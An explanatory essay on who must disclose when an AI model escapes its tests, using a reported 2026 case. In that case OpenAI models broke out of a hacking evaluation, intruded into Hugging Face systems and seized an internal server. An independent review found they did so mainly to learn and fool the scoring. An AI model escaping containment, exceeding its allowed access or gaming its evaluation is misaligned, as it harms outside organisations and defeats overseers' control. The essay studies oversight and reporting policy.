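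A contractor answers first to its customer. Pentagon contract rules give it 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects the department's data. California's SB 53 might not apply if it conflicted with the federal contract. The payroll company could sue the contractor. The contractor could argue that it built the model to the government's specifications, but that defence looks weak when the model did something nobody specified. No court has ruled on that question, and the government could still intervene in the lawsuit to protect secrets.

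An unlisted company would owe California no report, because the escape hurt nobody. It must not lie to people who buy its shares, but it may stay silent. A listed company may also stay silent unless the escape is material to its shareholders. The SEC's four-day rule for reporting cyberattacks covers the company's own systems. An escaped model has usually broken through some of those, so the rule might apply to that part of the incident. At a trillion-dollar company, the lawyers would probably decide the incident was too small to report.

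The table assumes that the payroll company announces the break-in within days. An asterisk marks a rule that nobody is known to have applied to an escaped AI model.

| | Agency, classified | Contractor to that agency | Unlisted company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told, and when | Congressional committees: 7 days if the breach is "major"*; intelligence committees if the agency considers it a serious failure* | The agency: 72 hours if its data is affected* | Nobody | Investors: 4 business days after the company decides the incident is material* |
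| Public knowledge after a week | An unknown intruder attacked a payroll company | The same | The same, plus anything the developer volunteers | The same, plus a filing if the incident is material |
| After three months | A FOIA refusal, or a list of withheld records | The same, perhaps with the contract's value | Voluntary reports; a state's complaint if it sues | The same, plus a quarterly report that may mention it |
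| After two years | Perhaps a redacted audit or a leak | Court papers, unless secrecy ends the case* | Emails and testimony, if someone sues and does not settle | The same, plus board minutes if shareholders obtain and file them |
| Who could stop the tests | The agency head or the president at once; Congress through the budget | The company, or the agency by a stop-work order | Executives and directors; a court, if a state asks | The same |
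| An insider's safest route | The inspector general | The agency's inspector general | The SEC or the state attorney general, if the facts fit their laws | The same, with more protection for telling a manager first |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Something close to the unlisted company's case happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with some safeguards switched off. The models got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. The public learned about the incident in stages.

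| Date | Source | What became known |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An unusually automated attack by an unidentified intruder |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| July 28 | OpenAI | The stronger model was an internal prototype never intended for release; the models had also used four accounts on other services |
| August 26 | OpenAI's technical report | A detailed timeline, including warning signs that OpenAI had missed |
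| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research | About 700 copies of the models had joined in the attack |

No US law is known to have required any of these disclosures. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the incident fell outside both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered it, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called its failure to cover the attack a mistake. European law is less clear, because the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but may not apply to internal testing.

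OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. An alarm on July 19 led its staff to the models' activity. On July 20 they found stolen Hugging Face credentials, contacted the company and confirmed the match, and on July 21 they told the public. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, and OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Because OpenAI might not have been able to keep its role secret for long, the episode is weak evidence that companies will voluntarily disclose incidents nobody else has noticed.

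The earlier warnings are a better test. In late May an OpenAI team saw a model exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 staff investigated an alert, traced it to the hacking tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. On July 5 they discovered that models had taken over an internal server. They rebuilt it and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about the flaw. In the first public announcement of the attack, OpenAI (2026) did not mention these events and said only that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The company described earlier incidents from training in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, then published the detailed timeline on August 26. Axios then reported the missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).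 An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

OpenAI's own reports explained one incident in great depth, but the public got its first idea of how many there had been through legal compulsion, when California's lawsuit gave a figure of more than 80 losses of control.

If an intelligence agency had been running the same tests, Hugging Face could still have made its July 16 announcement, but the public might never have learned more. Britain's AI Security Institute was much more open about its own accident, but it had no secret project to protect.

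### What the independent review could and could not cover

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood to study how the models had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in unusual detail. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the events of May and the models' later attack on OpenAI's own network. The company's investigation and planned repairs were also outside the scope.

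OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The reviewers stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, apart from redactions they noted in the text.

Even on these terms, the review changed the explanation of the incident. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they broke in mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that reason for breaking in, which matters for preventing a repeat. The reviewers had planned to stay two days, but after they pointed out gaps, OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data, which improved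 the review.

### Rules that follow the technology

The four columns of the table would look more alike if the duty to report depended on what a model did, regardless of who owned it. Existing laws mostly base that duty on harm or on the owner's finances, and the July attack triggered neither kind.

Charnock and colleagues propose requiring developers to publish how the models they use internally score on tests of AI research ability, with every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that the strongest models score near the top of some of these tests, which makes the scores less informative. They also ask what monitoring is in place, whether anyone has tried to defeat it, and what the developer plans to do when a model misbehaves. In July, these questions about safeguards would have been more useful than the scores. The employee who spoke to Booth said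 OpenAI did not by default monitor models undergoing evaluation, and a truthful answer would have exposed that gap.

Their definition, however, covers only models that developers have put to work on important internal tasks, such as research or writing code. A prototype still being tested might not count. A reporting law would do better to cover a model from the start of its training.

The rule would also need a sensible threshold. One company counted more than 80 escapes from test environments, and if each required a public notice, readers would soon ignore the notices. One workable threshold would be to report contained escapes to a regulator in confidence and publish any that reached another organisation's systems. Only Congress could apply such a rule to federal agencies, because state law cannot bind them.

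For a government project, Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for specialised auditors and an expert board comes closest. It would give someone outside the chain of command the knowledge and power to stop the tests, but it would not by itself ensure that the payroll company or the public learned anything.

Aviation shows the limits of a rule of this kind. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents involving airliners, private planes and many government aircraft, and publishes its findings. But it has no authority over aircraft that the armed forces or intelligence agencies operate. According to The Decoder, METR has urged similar independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehaviour. Congress would face heavy pressure to make the same exception for AI, and that exception would cover a secret AGI project.

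### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 several developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their organisations with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason. Outsiders have usually tested finished models shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the July attack arose much earlier in development, and the prototype was never going to be released.

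Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees would have such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI's published terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, and OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

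OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The July prototype was such a model. If Transluce found another one escaping its tests, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the safety committee of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, which receives the full findings. Apollo Research has more time than Transluce, with six people working for four months. Its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

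Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the pledge Sam Altman made on September 12, but welcomes it because nobody was forcing the company to do anything. Its voluntary basis is also a weakness, because the evaluators' rights come from contracts with the company, and a government that took over the project could decline to renew them or admit only people with security clearances.

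OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises from September 29. On December 3 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the Accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. No publicly known rule requires the auditors' findings to be published. The promises also do not bind a government project.

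### The case for secrecy

Publishing a full account of an escape can help attackers. In July the models used flaws unknown to the software's makers, and until the makers issued fixes, anyone who read the details could have attacked other users. OpenAI also expects criminals to copy the way its models worked together. An announcement can also attract thieves, because it identifies the laboratory that holds an unreleased model with rare abilities. If a government owned the laboratory, a rival state would learn roughly how advanced the project was and might speed up its own, with less care for safety.

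Publicity can also make people inside a project less honest. Subpoenas and a lawsuit followed OpenAI's disclosure of the attack, so another developer's lawyers might well advise staff to investigate less and write less down. Wijk and colleagues felt similar pressure. They stand by their conclusions, but say that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

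The danger of copying is a good reason to withhold methods and to wait until the repairs are done, but not to hide the event. A project can briefly disclose that an escape has happened, whom it affected and whether it is over while giving a thief very little help. On July 21, OpenAI said that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but it kept most of the details for its report five weeks later.

A secret government project is a harder case, because the notice would reveal that the project exists. Congress could require the agency to tell a cleared, independent investigator about the incident at once and to publish the notice by a fixed date unless a court agreed to a delay. Officials would probably ask for delays often, and judges tend to defer to them on security, so the public might still wait years.

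Federal aviation law addresses the worry about candour by barring the use of the safety board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, though the parties can still gather the underlying facts themselves. Congress could give an AI investigator's reports the same protection. States could still seek penalties, and perhaps they should be able to when a company has ignored repeated warnings.

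None of the arguments for secrecy gives the developer much reason to keep the truth from the payroll company. The company has to work out what the model took and block the route it used to get in, and it can promise confidentiality in return for the facts.
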